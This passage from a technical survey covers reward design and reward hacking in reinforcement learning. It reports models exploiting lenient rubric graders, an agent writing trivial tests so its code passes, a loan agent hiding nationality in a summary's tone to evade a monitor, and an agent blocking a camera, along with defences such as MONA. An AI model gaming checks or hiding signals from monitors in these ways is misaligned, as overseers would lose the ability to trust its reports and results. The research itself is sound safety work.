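One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. Its rubric has two essential criteria, the correct formula and a safe dose of about 150 mEq over four hours. It also has three important criteria, one optional criterion and one pitfall, and the weights sum to 5.3. A response that meets every criterion except the safe dose scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81, while one that meets only the two essential criteria scores 2/5.3, or 0.38. The weighted sum therefore ranks the first response well above the second, even though the first lacks the safe dose that the rubric marks as essential.

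Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall score from 1 to 10, which worked best. Compared with a grader giving the same kind of score without a rubric, this led to relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It was only slightly better than using a grader that had the reference answer. GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from fitting the model to that particular grader.

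The importance labels made little difference. In a separate test on HealthBench, models scored 37.2% when trained with full rubrics and 38.8% when trained without the labels. Removing the pitfall criteria left the score at 37.2%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Having a broad set of criteria seems to have helped more than ranking them by importance, at least when a language model wrote the rubrics.

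### Mandatory criteria

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLR³, which sets the whole reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. The response without the safe dose would then earn 0 instead of 0.81. But when every attempt in a group fails an essential criterion, they all earn 0, so GRPO has no reward differences to learn from, even if some attempts were much better than others.

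RLR³ also limits the mistakes the grader can make. When a criterion has a definite answer, such as a number or a time, a language model extracts the value from the response and a program checks it. The extracting model doesn't see the correct value, so it can't copy that value by mistake. For tasks with images, the grader doesn't see the image either, so it can't work out the answer itself and credit a response that never stated it.

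On three training sets, RLR³ raised the average score over 15 image-and-text benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with rewarding only the final answer. These comparisons change several things at once, so they don't show how much the mandatory criteria contributed. In separate checks, hiding the answers and images and using programs where possible meant fewer failed responses wrongly received credit.

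### How models exploit the grader and the rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the reward from rubrics is genuine. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they had three frontier models check the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three rejected.

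| Grader in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit on only about 10% of medical criteria and 20% of scientific ones. Its error rate on ordinary responses was a poor guide to its reliability as a reward, because training favours the responses it misjudges. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger grader kept improving. Medical models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in exploitation with the weak grader.

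The most common error, about a third of the 53,447 cases, was giving full credit to a response that met only one part of a criterion. On the bicarbonate question, for example, a grader might accept a dose of 150 mEq without the four-hour period. Graders also credited claims that a response only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact point. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Making a criterion mandatory does not protect against these errors, because a grader that wrongly accepts the dose also lets the response through the gate.

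A better grader doesn't solve the problem if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the stronger grader to the model before training. The three frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

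The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a warning or a format, and only 8.6% rewarded accuracy or the absence of something unwanted. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it can go wrong. The trained models wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, and each configuration had only one training run. The judges were language models, though they agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

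Researchers have proposed several remedies. Mahmoud and colleagues decide when to stop training without using outside judges. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely the same answers would be without it. This gap narrows as the model learns what the rubric asks for. It stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the point where the frontier models' scores peaked, while the weak grader's own scores kept rising. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) adds known biases to a grader to show when a model starts to exploit them. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training. According to that paper, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step so that the rubric keeps changing.

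## Capture the Flag: an outer loop that chooses the inner reward

With HERON and rubrics, a person or a language model decides in advance which measures matter most. A designer who can recognise success, but can't say how much each step towards it is worth, can use a slower learning process to set those values. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues did this for a team video game in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018). Their agent, For The Win (FTW), learns from rewards for events during a match, while an outer loop adjusts the size of those rewards according to who wins. A later version appeared in *Science* in 2019.

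The game is Capture the Flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena, a first-person shooter. Each team has a flag at its base. A player scores by carrying the other team's flag home and touching their own flag, which must be in its place. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Training matches were two against two, on randomly generated maps.

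An agent sees the game from its own viewpoint as an 84-by-84-pixel image and chooses one of 540 actions 15 times a second. It makes 4,500 decisions in a match, and the result is only a win, a loss or a draw. Jaderberg and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward half a minute away counts for about 1% of its value, and at the start of a match the reward for winning counts for almost nothing.

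### Points for the inner loop, wins for the outer loop

The game records 13 kinds of event. By default, a player gets 6 points for capturing a flag, 5 when a teammate captures one, and 2 for tagging an opponent who has the flag. Tagging any other opponent, picking up the enemy flag and returning one's own flag earn 1 point each. The other seven events, which include being tagged and anything the opponents do with a flag, earn no points.

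These points are a poor substitute for winning. A player earns 7 points for picking up a flag and capturing it, and the same 7 for tagging seven opponents who aren't carrying a flag, even though those tags add nothing to the team's score. A player also loses no points when the opposing team captures a flag.

FTW replaces the default points with a table w that gives each event its own internal reward. If ρ_t is the event at step t, the agent's reward is w(ρ_t). For agent p in the population, the inner loop trains the policy π to maximise

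J_inner(π | w) = E[Σ γᵗ w(ρ_t)],

and the outer loop adjusts w and the learning settings φ to maximise

J_outer(w, φ) = P(the team of π^(w,φ) wins),

where π^(w,φ) is the policy that the inner loop produces with those rewards and settings. Both averages run over random maps, teammates and opponents. In the terms of Singh and colleagues, the probability of winning is the fitness and w is the reward function.

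### Evaluate, copy and mutate

The outer loop uses population-based training, which tests and changes the rewards while the agents learn, because training a new agent from scratch for every candidate w would be too slow. FTW had a population of 30 agents, each with its own network, w and settings, such as the learning rate. The agents trained by playing matches with and against one another, and a matchmaking rule favoured players of similar skill so that the result was uncertain.

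The evaluation step uses Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess. Each agent has a rating based on its training matches, and a team's rating is the sum of its players' ratings. The probability that two copies of agent A beat two copies of agent B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−2(A − B)/400)),

where A and B stand for the two ratings. If agent A has a rating of 1,100 and agent B has 1,000, the probability is about 76%.

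From time to time, the outer loop compares an agent with another from the population. If one has an estimated chance of at least 70% of beating the other, the weaker agent copies the stronger one's network, internal rewards and settings. Each inherited reward or setting then has a 5% chance of mutating, which moves it up or down by 20%. For example, an internal reward of 2.0 for picking up the flag might become 1.6 or 2.4. The agent then trains for 1,000 matches before its rewards and settings can change again, which gives its policy time to adapt to the new rewards.

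The designers still limited this search by choosing the 13 events and fixing the sign of each one's starting reward, positive for events that help the team and negative for the rest. The starting size was random, between 0.1 and 10. A 20% mutation can't change a reward's sign, so the outer loop adjusts only how much each event matters.

These weights changed during training, which a single fixed table would not allow. The reward for picking up the enemy flag started large and later fell. The reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture both doubled. Agents defended their home base more often towards the end, in line with the larger penalty.

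### How strong the agents became

After about 450,000 matches each, the agents were stronger than experienced human players. Jaderberg and colleagues held tournaments with 40 people who had played first-person games before, on maps new to both the people and the agents. Teams of two humans captured an average of 16 fewer flags per match than teams of two FTW agents.

Some of this advantage came from speed and aim. The agents attempted a tag 258 milliseconds after an opponent appeared, compared with 559 for humans, and 80% of the agents' tags succeeded, compared with 48% for humans. The researchers also tested the agents, without retraining them, after discarding enough of their successful tags to match human accuracy. The agents still won more often than humans did.

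Two professional games testers then looked for weaknesses in a fixed pair of agents. After six hours on one complex map, they could win consistently. They had drawn the map, worked out the agents' preferred routes and coordinated their own captures to avoid them. When each match used a new random map, the testers won only 25% of matches and drew 6.3%, even after twelve hours of practice. The inner and outer loops had both trained the agents on changing maps, and neither gave them a way to adapt to opponents who studied one map for hours.

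### How much the evolved reward contributed

An agent trained against copies of itself with only the final result as a reward learned nothing. With the game's default points, which Jaderberg and colleagues describe as hand-tuned shaping, the same kind of agent did learn, but its skill levelled off below strong humans and well below FTW. We can't attribute the whole gap between this agent and FTW to the evolved reward, because FTW also had a population of opponents, evolved learning settings and a different network. Part of that network updates at every step and part only every 5 to 20 steps, which helps the agent use its memory. The slow part sets no goals and gives no rewards, so it is not a manager in HIRO's sense.

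The researchers also added the components one at a time. They tested the resulting agents on "fetch", a version of the game without opponents in which two copies of an agent collect as many flags as they can.

| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Copies of itself, default points | 9 |
| Population, default points | 14 |
| Population, evolved rewards | 23 |
| Full FTW, with the two-speed network | 37 |

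The second and third agents differ only in their rewards, because population-based training adjusted the learning settings of both. The evolved rewards therefore account for 9 flags of the last agent's 28-flag lead over the first, and the two-speed network accounts for 14. Fetch has no opponents, so it mainly tests navigation and cooperation. It can't measure how much the evolved rewards improved the agents' tagging or defence, which the outer loop came to reward more heavily.

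It is also unclear which property of the evolved rewards helped. They gave a non-zero value to all 13 events, while the default points covered six. Agents trained with random but fixed values for all 13 might have gained some of the benefit without evolution. Training new agents from the start on the final evolved values would separate the effect of good values from the effect of changing them during training. The published ablations include neither experiment.

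### Why a limited learner can need a different reward

FTW's event rewards, like the thirst penalty in Singh and colleagues' experiments, help because they give a learner with limited experience a signal soon after its decisions.

In the same experiments, the simplest reward in the hunger task was positive for a step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Agents with this reward did much worse than those whose reward could also be negative when they were hungry. Subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies when all lives have the same length, but it does affect exploration. All the agents' value estimates started near 0, so a penalty of 0.05 on every hungry step pushes the estimates for familiar actions below 0 and makes untried actions look better. Without the penalty, nothing pushes the agent towards untried actions. Singh and colleagues suggest this as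 the probable explanation.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, more directly tested the connection between a learner's limits and its best reward. Their agent lived in a grid with three dead-end corridors and looked for a worm at the end of one of them. When it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. The designer's reward was 1 for each worm. The agent learned a model of the grid and planned a fixed number of steps ahead, so the researchers could vary how limited it was by changing that number.

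An agent that plans three steps ahead has no basis for a choice when the worm is six steps away, because all its plans earn 0. It moves at random and often goes back over the same squares. Sorg and colleagues therefore searched over internal rewards of the form

r = β₁ × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. An action it took two steps ago earns 0.5β₂, while one it last took 100 steps ago earns 0.99β₂. With a positive β₂, the agent has a reason to keep moving to places it has not visited recently.

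The best internal reward helped at intermediate planning depths, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead. At depth 0 the agent acted at random whatever its reward, so no reward could help. At depth 8 it could see the worm's reward from anywhere in the grid, and the designer's own reward was already optimal. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an agent without limits never gains from a separate internal reward.

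In another version, the agent planned without a depth limit but could see the worm only when standing on it, and it had no record of which corridors it had just checked. With the designer's reward, it ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate one about every 170 steps. The best internal reward put a weight of 0.989 on recency and 0.147 on eating, and with it the agent ate a worm about every 13 steps. An agent that kept track of the places it had checked ate one about every 9 steps. Changing the reward therefore removed most of the loss from the missing memory, although the agent's model of the grid was still wrong.

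The best reward depends on the agent's particular weakness. In a third grid, the shortest route led through a dark room whose two squares looked the same to the agent. An agent with the designer's reward kept entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The best internal reward penalised places where the model's predictions were poor, so the agent went the long way round and ate more than six times as many worms. The same reward also worked well in a different grid, where the agent's model did not account for a strong fan, although the researchers had not optimised the reward for that grid.

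### Following the gradient through one update

Sorg and colleagues sampled many reward functions and ran an agent with each one. Population-based training takes less compute because it changes rewards during learning, but it also treats the inner loop as a black box, trying a change and then comparing the results. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018), Zheng, Oh and Singh instead calculate how a small change to the internal reward would affect the learner's next policy, and how that policy would affect the task return.

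A network with parameters η gives an intrinsic reward r_η(s, a) for each action. The policy has parameters θ and learns from the task reward plus λ times the intrinsic reward, where λ sets the weight of the second. Let G_t be the discounted sum of both from step t on:

G_t = Σ γⁱ⁻ᵗ (r_i + λ r_η(s_i, a_i)), summed over i ≥ t.

The basic policy-gradient update makes an action more likely in proportion to this return:

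θ′ = θ + α G_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t),

where α is the learning rate. The outer loop seeks the change in η that most increases J, the expected return from the task reward alone. Since η affects the next policy only through θ′, the chain rule gives

∇_η J = ∇_θ′ J · ∇_η θ′.

For the second factor, the only part of the update that depends on η is the intrinsic reward inside G_t, so

∇_η θ′ = αλ [Σ γⁱ⁻ᵗ ∇_η r_η(s_i, a_i)] ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t).

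The first factor asks how the new policy's task return changes with its parameters. Estimating it directly would take a new attempt with the updated policy. Zheng and colleagues reuse the old attempt and correct for the change of policy:

∇_θ′ J ≈ G_t^task × ∇_θ′ π_θ′(a_t | s_t) / π_θ(a_t | s_t),

where G_t^task contains only the task rewards. The outer loop then moves η a small step in the direction of ∇_η J.

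In this example, an agent chooses once between two actions. The task reward is 1 for action A and 0 for action B. The policy has one parameter, θ, with P(A) = σ(θ). Because θ starts at 0, each action initially has a probability of 0.5. The intrinsic reward for A is η, which also starts at 0, and α and λ are both 1.

The average update is θ′ = 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 + η) = 0.25, which raises the probability of A to 0.562. θ′ rises by 0.25 per unit of η, and the task return rises by 0.562 × 0.438 = 0.246 per unit of θ′. The product of these two rates is about 0.06, so the outer loop increases η, and the next update will favour A more strongly. If B were the better action, the task return would fall as θ′ rose, so the product would be negative and the outer loop would decrease η.

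Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari games and five simulated robots. It improved on the same learner without intrinsic rewards in all 15 games, and by more than 10% in nine of them. It also beat a learner with a small constant bonus for staying alive in every game except Space Invaders and Asterix. But the researchers reported the best results from up to 24 combinations of two additional settings, while the basic learner kept its default settings. Part of the gain may therefore come from this extra tuning.

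The robot tests had no such tuning for each task. To make the task rewards harder to learn from, the researchers gave the policy their sum every 20 steps. Learned intrinsic rewards improved the results on four robots and made them worse on the fifth, the ant. In another test, the policy trained on only the intrinsic reward, while the outer loop still used the task reward. This worked about as well as training on both rewards for three of the five robots, worse for Hopper and better for HalfCheetah. The intrinsic reward therefore carried enough information about the task to train a policy by itself.

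The gradient allows far more frequent changes. In the Atari runs, the intrinsic reward changed after every 80 steps of experience, or about 625,000 times in 50 million steps, while an FTW agent could mutate at most about 450 times in two billion steps. But the gradient in this derivation covers only one policy update, so it can't account for a reward for exploring now that pays off thousands of updates later. FTW's outer loop allows 1,000 matches between mutations, so it can capture slower effects. Jaderberg and colleagues describe its choices as greedy too, because an agent that is behind may copy a rival before its own rewards have had time to work.

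### Learning the update rule itself

Zheng and colleagues used the outer loop to set the reward but kept a standard update rule for the policy. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) described it as still an open question whether an automated search could find alternatives to basic ideas such as value functions. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025, *Nature*) used a large-scale search of this kind to produce DiscoRL, an update rule in the form of a neural network.

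An ordinary agent makes predictions whose meaning a programmer has fixed, such as the expected return from a state. A hand-written formula turns these predictions and the rewards into a loss, the quantity that training minimises. DiscoRL's agents also make predictions that have no fixed meaning at the start. A second network, the meta-network, replaces the formula and determines the loss for both the policy and the predictions.

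The meta-network starts with random parameters, so its updates are useless at first. Many agents learn at the same time, each in its own environment, using the same meta-network. The outer loop estimates their performance, calculates how changing the meta-network would have improved it, and makes that change. This extends Zheng and colleagues' calculation from a reward to the whole update rule. The finished rule can then train new agents in other environments.

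The researchers developed the first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in the same 3D platform that FTW used. They then added ProcGen and DMLab-30 to the training environments to produce the second version, Disco103. They also tested both versions on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack, and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

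Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL matched or outperformed leading hand-designed algorithms on several of these benchmarks. The rule also improved as they added more and harder environments to the search. The tests on new environments are the most informative, since a rule found using Atari games could do well on them but be specific to them. The rule also worked for agents with many more parameters than those in the search. The researchers found that the new predictions contained information about upcoming events, such as large rewards, and about how varied the policy's actions would be.

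### What each outer loop can change

These methods give the outer loop very different amounts of freedom:

| Method | What the outer loop can change | What it tries to increase |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | One reward for each combination of a few state features | Fitness over a lifetime |
| Sorg and colleagues | Weights on a few features chosen by hand | The designer's reward |
| FTW | The sizes of 13 event rewards, and learning settings | The probability of winning |
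| Zheng and colleagues | A network that can reward any observation and action | Task return after the next update |
| DiscoRL | The loss for the policy and its predictions | Performance across many environments |

FTW's outer loop can make defence more valuable, but it can't reward an agent for staying near its teammate, because the table has no event for that. The intrinsic reward network could learn to reward this from the image, with the reward limited to between −1 and 1 per step. DiscoRL leaves the environment's reward as it is and changes how the agent learns from it. Its meta-network could in principle produce some of the same effects as an extra reward, because it controls the update directly.

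The more freedom an outer loop has, the harder its result is to inspect. A researcher can print FTW's 13 numbers and see that the reward for picking up a flag has fallen. Zheng and colleagues had to run their trained agents for 100,000 steps and plot the average reward for each action to show that the reward depended on the state. Working out what DiscoRL's predictions meant also took separate analysis. An outer loop may find an effective rule that nobody would have written, but the rule it finds may also have unwanted effects.

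No experiment has tested all these outer loops on the same task with the same amount of computing. More broadly, *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes a severe lack of comparisons between methods for learning a learning algorithm. FTW's results show that an outer loop can find useful rewards in a complex game, but not that evolution finds them better than following a gradient would.

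## Myopic training: incentives that an outer loop can restore

FTW's outer loop adjusted the rewards for single events to serve a goal decided only at the end of a match. In other systems, designers want to keep long-run effects out of training. A news service, for instance, might train a model to predict which article each user will click. The model can become more accurate by predicting better or by changing its audience, for example by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. Such changes take time, so a designer may try to prevent them with myopic training, which reinforces each action only according to its immediate reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that adding an outer loop can defeat this precaution even when the reward stays the same.

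They use three terms for incentives:

- An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance.
- It is revealed to a learner if the learner, with enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden.
- It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way.

In the news example, the incentive to drive users away exists whenever some users are easier to predict than others. Myopic training may hide it. Even if training reveals the incentive, the model may not pursue it, because working out which articles drive people away could be too hard. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two very simple tests in which a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive that training revealed.

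### A prediction that makes the next one easier

In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step. Both have a mean of 0. The variance of y₂ is always 1, while the variance of y₁ depends on the learner's previous prediction of y₂. If that prediction was above 0.5, the variance of y₁ is 0, so y₁ is certain to be 0. Otherwise its variance is σ².

The loss is the squared error. For a target with a mean of 0, the expected squared error of a prediction c is the target's variance plus c². The best immediate prediction for both numbers is therefore 0. A prediction just above 0.5 for y₂ adds about 0.25 to the current loss, but it removes σ² from the loss at the next step. With σ² = 1, a learner that makes the same predictions at every step, with 0 for y₁, has these average losses:

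| Prediction of y₂ | Loss on y₁ | Loss on y₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Just above 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The incentive to predict more than 0.5 exists whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. A learner passes the test if it predicts 0 despite this incentive.

Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent passed the test. The gradient for the prediction of y₂ depends only on the current error, not on the reduction in error on the next y₁, so on average each update moves the prediction towards 0.

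Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, the outer loop that FTW used. Here it ranked learners by their loss on the last step before each comparison. Suppose one learner starts by predicting 0.8 for y₂. Its expected loss is 0 + 1.64, compared with 2 for a learner that predicts 0, so the outer loop tends to copy the first learner before gradient descent brings its prediction below 0.5. With large populations, learners often failed the test.

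### A prisoner's dilemma against the agent's past self

The second test uses reinforcement learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate. Here the other player's move is the agent's own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
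|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore earns −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. The discount factor is 0, so the agent should learn to defect. Cooperation counts as a failure in this test because it means later rewards have influenced training.

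The policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting, and the inner loop used a basic policy-gradient method. Without an outer loop, the agents almost always learned to defect. With population-based training, they often cooperated, although the inner loop still used a discount factor of 0 and the outer loop ranked agents by their reward on only one step.

Shorter intervals between comparisons led to more cooperation, because the outer loop had more chances to copy agents before the inner loop trained them to defect. Krueger and colleagues also tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. Larger populations cooperated more, since they were more likely to include an agent that cooperated unusually often.

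Agents cooperated even when the outer loop compared them after every step, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Suppose five agents all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 on its first step, and the outer loop copies it. But from its second step of defecting, each defector earns −0.5 and ranks below the remaining cooperators. A high reward on one step usually means the agent cooperated on the previous step, so selecting for current reward also selects for past cooperation.

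The researchers tested the two explanations separately. In one experiment, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that followed the gradient of the total reward over the last T steps. Agents then cooperated only when T was greater than 1, as the time-horizon explanation predicts.

The other experiment used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop. If both previous actions were equally common, defecting would average a reward of 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent usually repeats its last action. If it does so 90% of the time, defecting averages 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.4, while cooperating averages 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1. Cooperating then has the higher average, even though the learner considers only the current reward.

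Ten of 30 Q-learning runs settled into mostly cooperating, and the behaviour persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. This happened only when the agent started with one artificial memory of defecting twice in a row and began as if it had just cooperated. With an ordinary start, the agent always learned to defect. The result shows that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it is only weak evidence that plain Q-learning often fails in this way.

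### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and move to a different copy after every step. So if a learner makes a sacrifice now, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit.

Suppose one learner in the prisoner's dilemma always cooperates and another always defects. If each stays in its own copy of the environment, the cooperator earns 0 per step and the defector earns −0.5, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. If they swap environments after every step, the cooperator always arrives where the other has just defected and earns −1, while the defector arrives where the other has just cooperated and earns 0.5. The outer loop then copies the defector, whose myopic behaviour is what the designer wanted.

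This works fully only if there are more copies of the environment than steps between the outer loop's comparisons. Otherwise, a learner can return to a copy and collect the benefit of its own sacrifice before the next comparison.

In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to the level of learners without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of 10 with a comparison after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also prevented the Q-learning failures in every run.

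### A simulated news service

The researchers then built a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. The top article has lasting effects on users of that type. They become more or less likely to return, depending on their interest in it, and more interested in its topic.

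Gradient descent trained the recommender to predict clicks. In the version with an outer loop, population-based training compared 20 recommenders by accuracy every ten steps. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with and without the outer loop, using the same random seeds.

With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but the user base and the users' interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the entire audience. Higher accuracy alone does not explain the greater change. Among equally accurate recommenders, those with the outer loop caused more change when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was lower.

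The researchers built the effects on users into the simulation, so it shows that an outer loop can strengthen such effects but doesn't show how often this happens on real news sites. The pattern also depended on the settings, and held when the user types were about equally common at the start and the audience's make-up changed faster than users' interests.

Context swapping did not work in the news simulation. It made no significant difference to the changes in users when the researchers combined it with population-based training, and it mainly slowed learning when they used it alone. The audiences in different copies of this simulation become less alike over time, so a recommender that moves to another copy may face users who need different recommendations, whereas every copy of the environment in the two simple tests calls for the same behaviour.

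### Specified and learned inner objectives

All the inner objectives so far are specified outside the policy, as a formula, a table or a separate reward network. FTW's 13 event rewards are an example. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) raises the possibility that a trained network might also run its own optimisation, using a learned objective that is encoded in its parameters and that nobody wrote down. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer and the learning algorithm that produced it the base optimizer. Even a well-chosen specified reward doesn't guarantee that a capable network will adopt the same objective, and aligning the learned objective with the designer's aims is the problem of inner alignment. The far-sighted behaviour in the tests by Krueger and colleagues came from selection by the outer loop, so it is not evidence of learned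 objectives. A predictor that always outputs 0.6 is not optimising anything, and the policy in the prisoner's dilemma was a single number.

### MONA: myopic training with an overseer's foresight

A purely myopic agent can't learn from the later results of its actions, so it may fail at tasks that require preparation. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to keep some foresight, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An overseer, either a person or another model, judges how useful each action will be for the rest of the task, and the agent receives this judgement as an immediate reward.

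In state s, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at later steps. MONA instead maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward from the task and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. Later rewards don't reinforce the action, so any preparation the agent learns has to come from the approval.

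MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get the high return. For example, suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The tests earn up to 0.1 for being correct, and the program earns up to 1 for passing them. If the tests are thorough, the agent's program passes 60% of them, and the total reward is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. If the agent instead writes ten trivial but correct tests, the program passes them all, and the total is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore reinforces writing trivial tests. With MONA, the test-writing step is trained only on its own reward, which is 0.1 in both cases, so the agent gains nothing from making the tests easy.

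Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to influence later states and rewards. MONA still leaves an incentive to influence the current approval, so an agent may learn to make a bad action look good to the overseer. The overseer can prevent a reward hack without recognising it, provided that the first step of the hack doesn't earn extra approval.

### Three tests of MONA

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In each setting, the two methods used the same rewards and differed only in training horizon.

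**Writing code and its tests.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests and then a program, much as in the example above. Another model scored whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. The researchers prompted the first model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve much.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was clearly exploiting the reward. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more training reward, but the MONA agents did better on separate, high-quality tests.

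The agent first summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. In the artificial data, the correct decision was to accept every Welsh applicant and reject every English one, while deciding by cash flow was correct 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one earned −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

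MONA agents scored about 0.4 and ordinary agents scored higher, but neither triggered the monitor. The ordinary agents had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. When two applications differed only in nationality, the summary described the English applicant's finances more negatively. When the researchers changed only the nationality, keeping the correct answer the same, the ordinary agents' reward fell sharply but the MONA agents' reward did not.

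The monitor may not have caused this concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent still used tone instead. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training, which made the hidden signal easier to discover than an open one.

**Blocking a camera.** In Camera Dropbox, an agent on a four-by-four grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. It should push in only one of the two boxes, and a camera ends the episode when it detects that one is in. The agent can push in both if it first blocks the camera with a box. The overseer's approval came from the value function of a policy that did the task correctly.

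MONA learned the intended behaviour with a horizon of one step, while longer horizons led the agent to block the camera. A neural network trained by PPO showed the same contrast. MONA also corrected a network that began training with the camera-blocking strategy, so it did more than steer exploration away from the hack.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the team's released PPO results. The ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent's rates were 0% and 99.9%. Heath did not retrain either agent, so the check confirms the published data but is not an independent replication.

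Farquhar and colleagues chose all three settings because they allow multi-step reward hacking, so the results don't show how common it is elsewhere. A fourth experiment, in which two agents bid in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to make the bidders collude, but the agents settled on the same competitive strategy under both methods.

### How approval can bring reward hacking back

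MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues describe six options, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves actions that would help.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without observing what happens.
3. The overseer relies on a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market.
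4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or the real environment and bases the approval on the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer bases the approval on the result.
6. The overseer uses the agent's actual results and repeats the calculations of ordinary reinforcement learning.

The main experiments with language models used the second option. The third can already let a hack through. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that the agent was using nationality.

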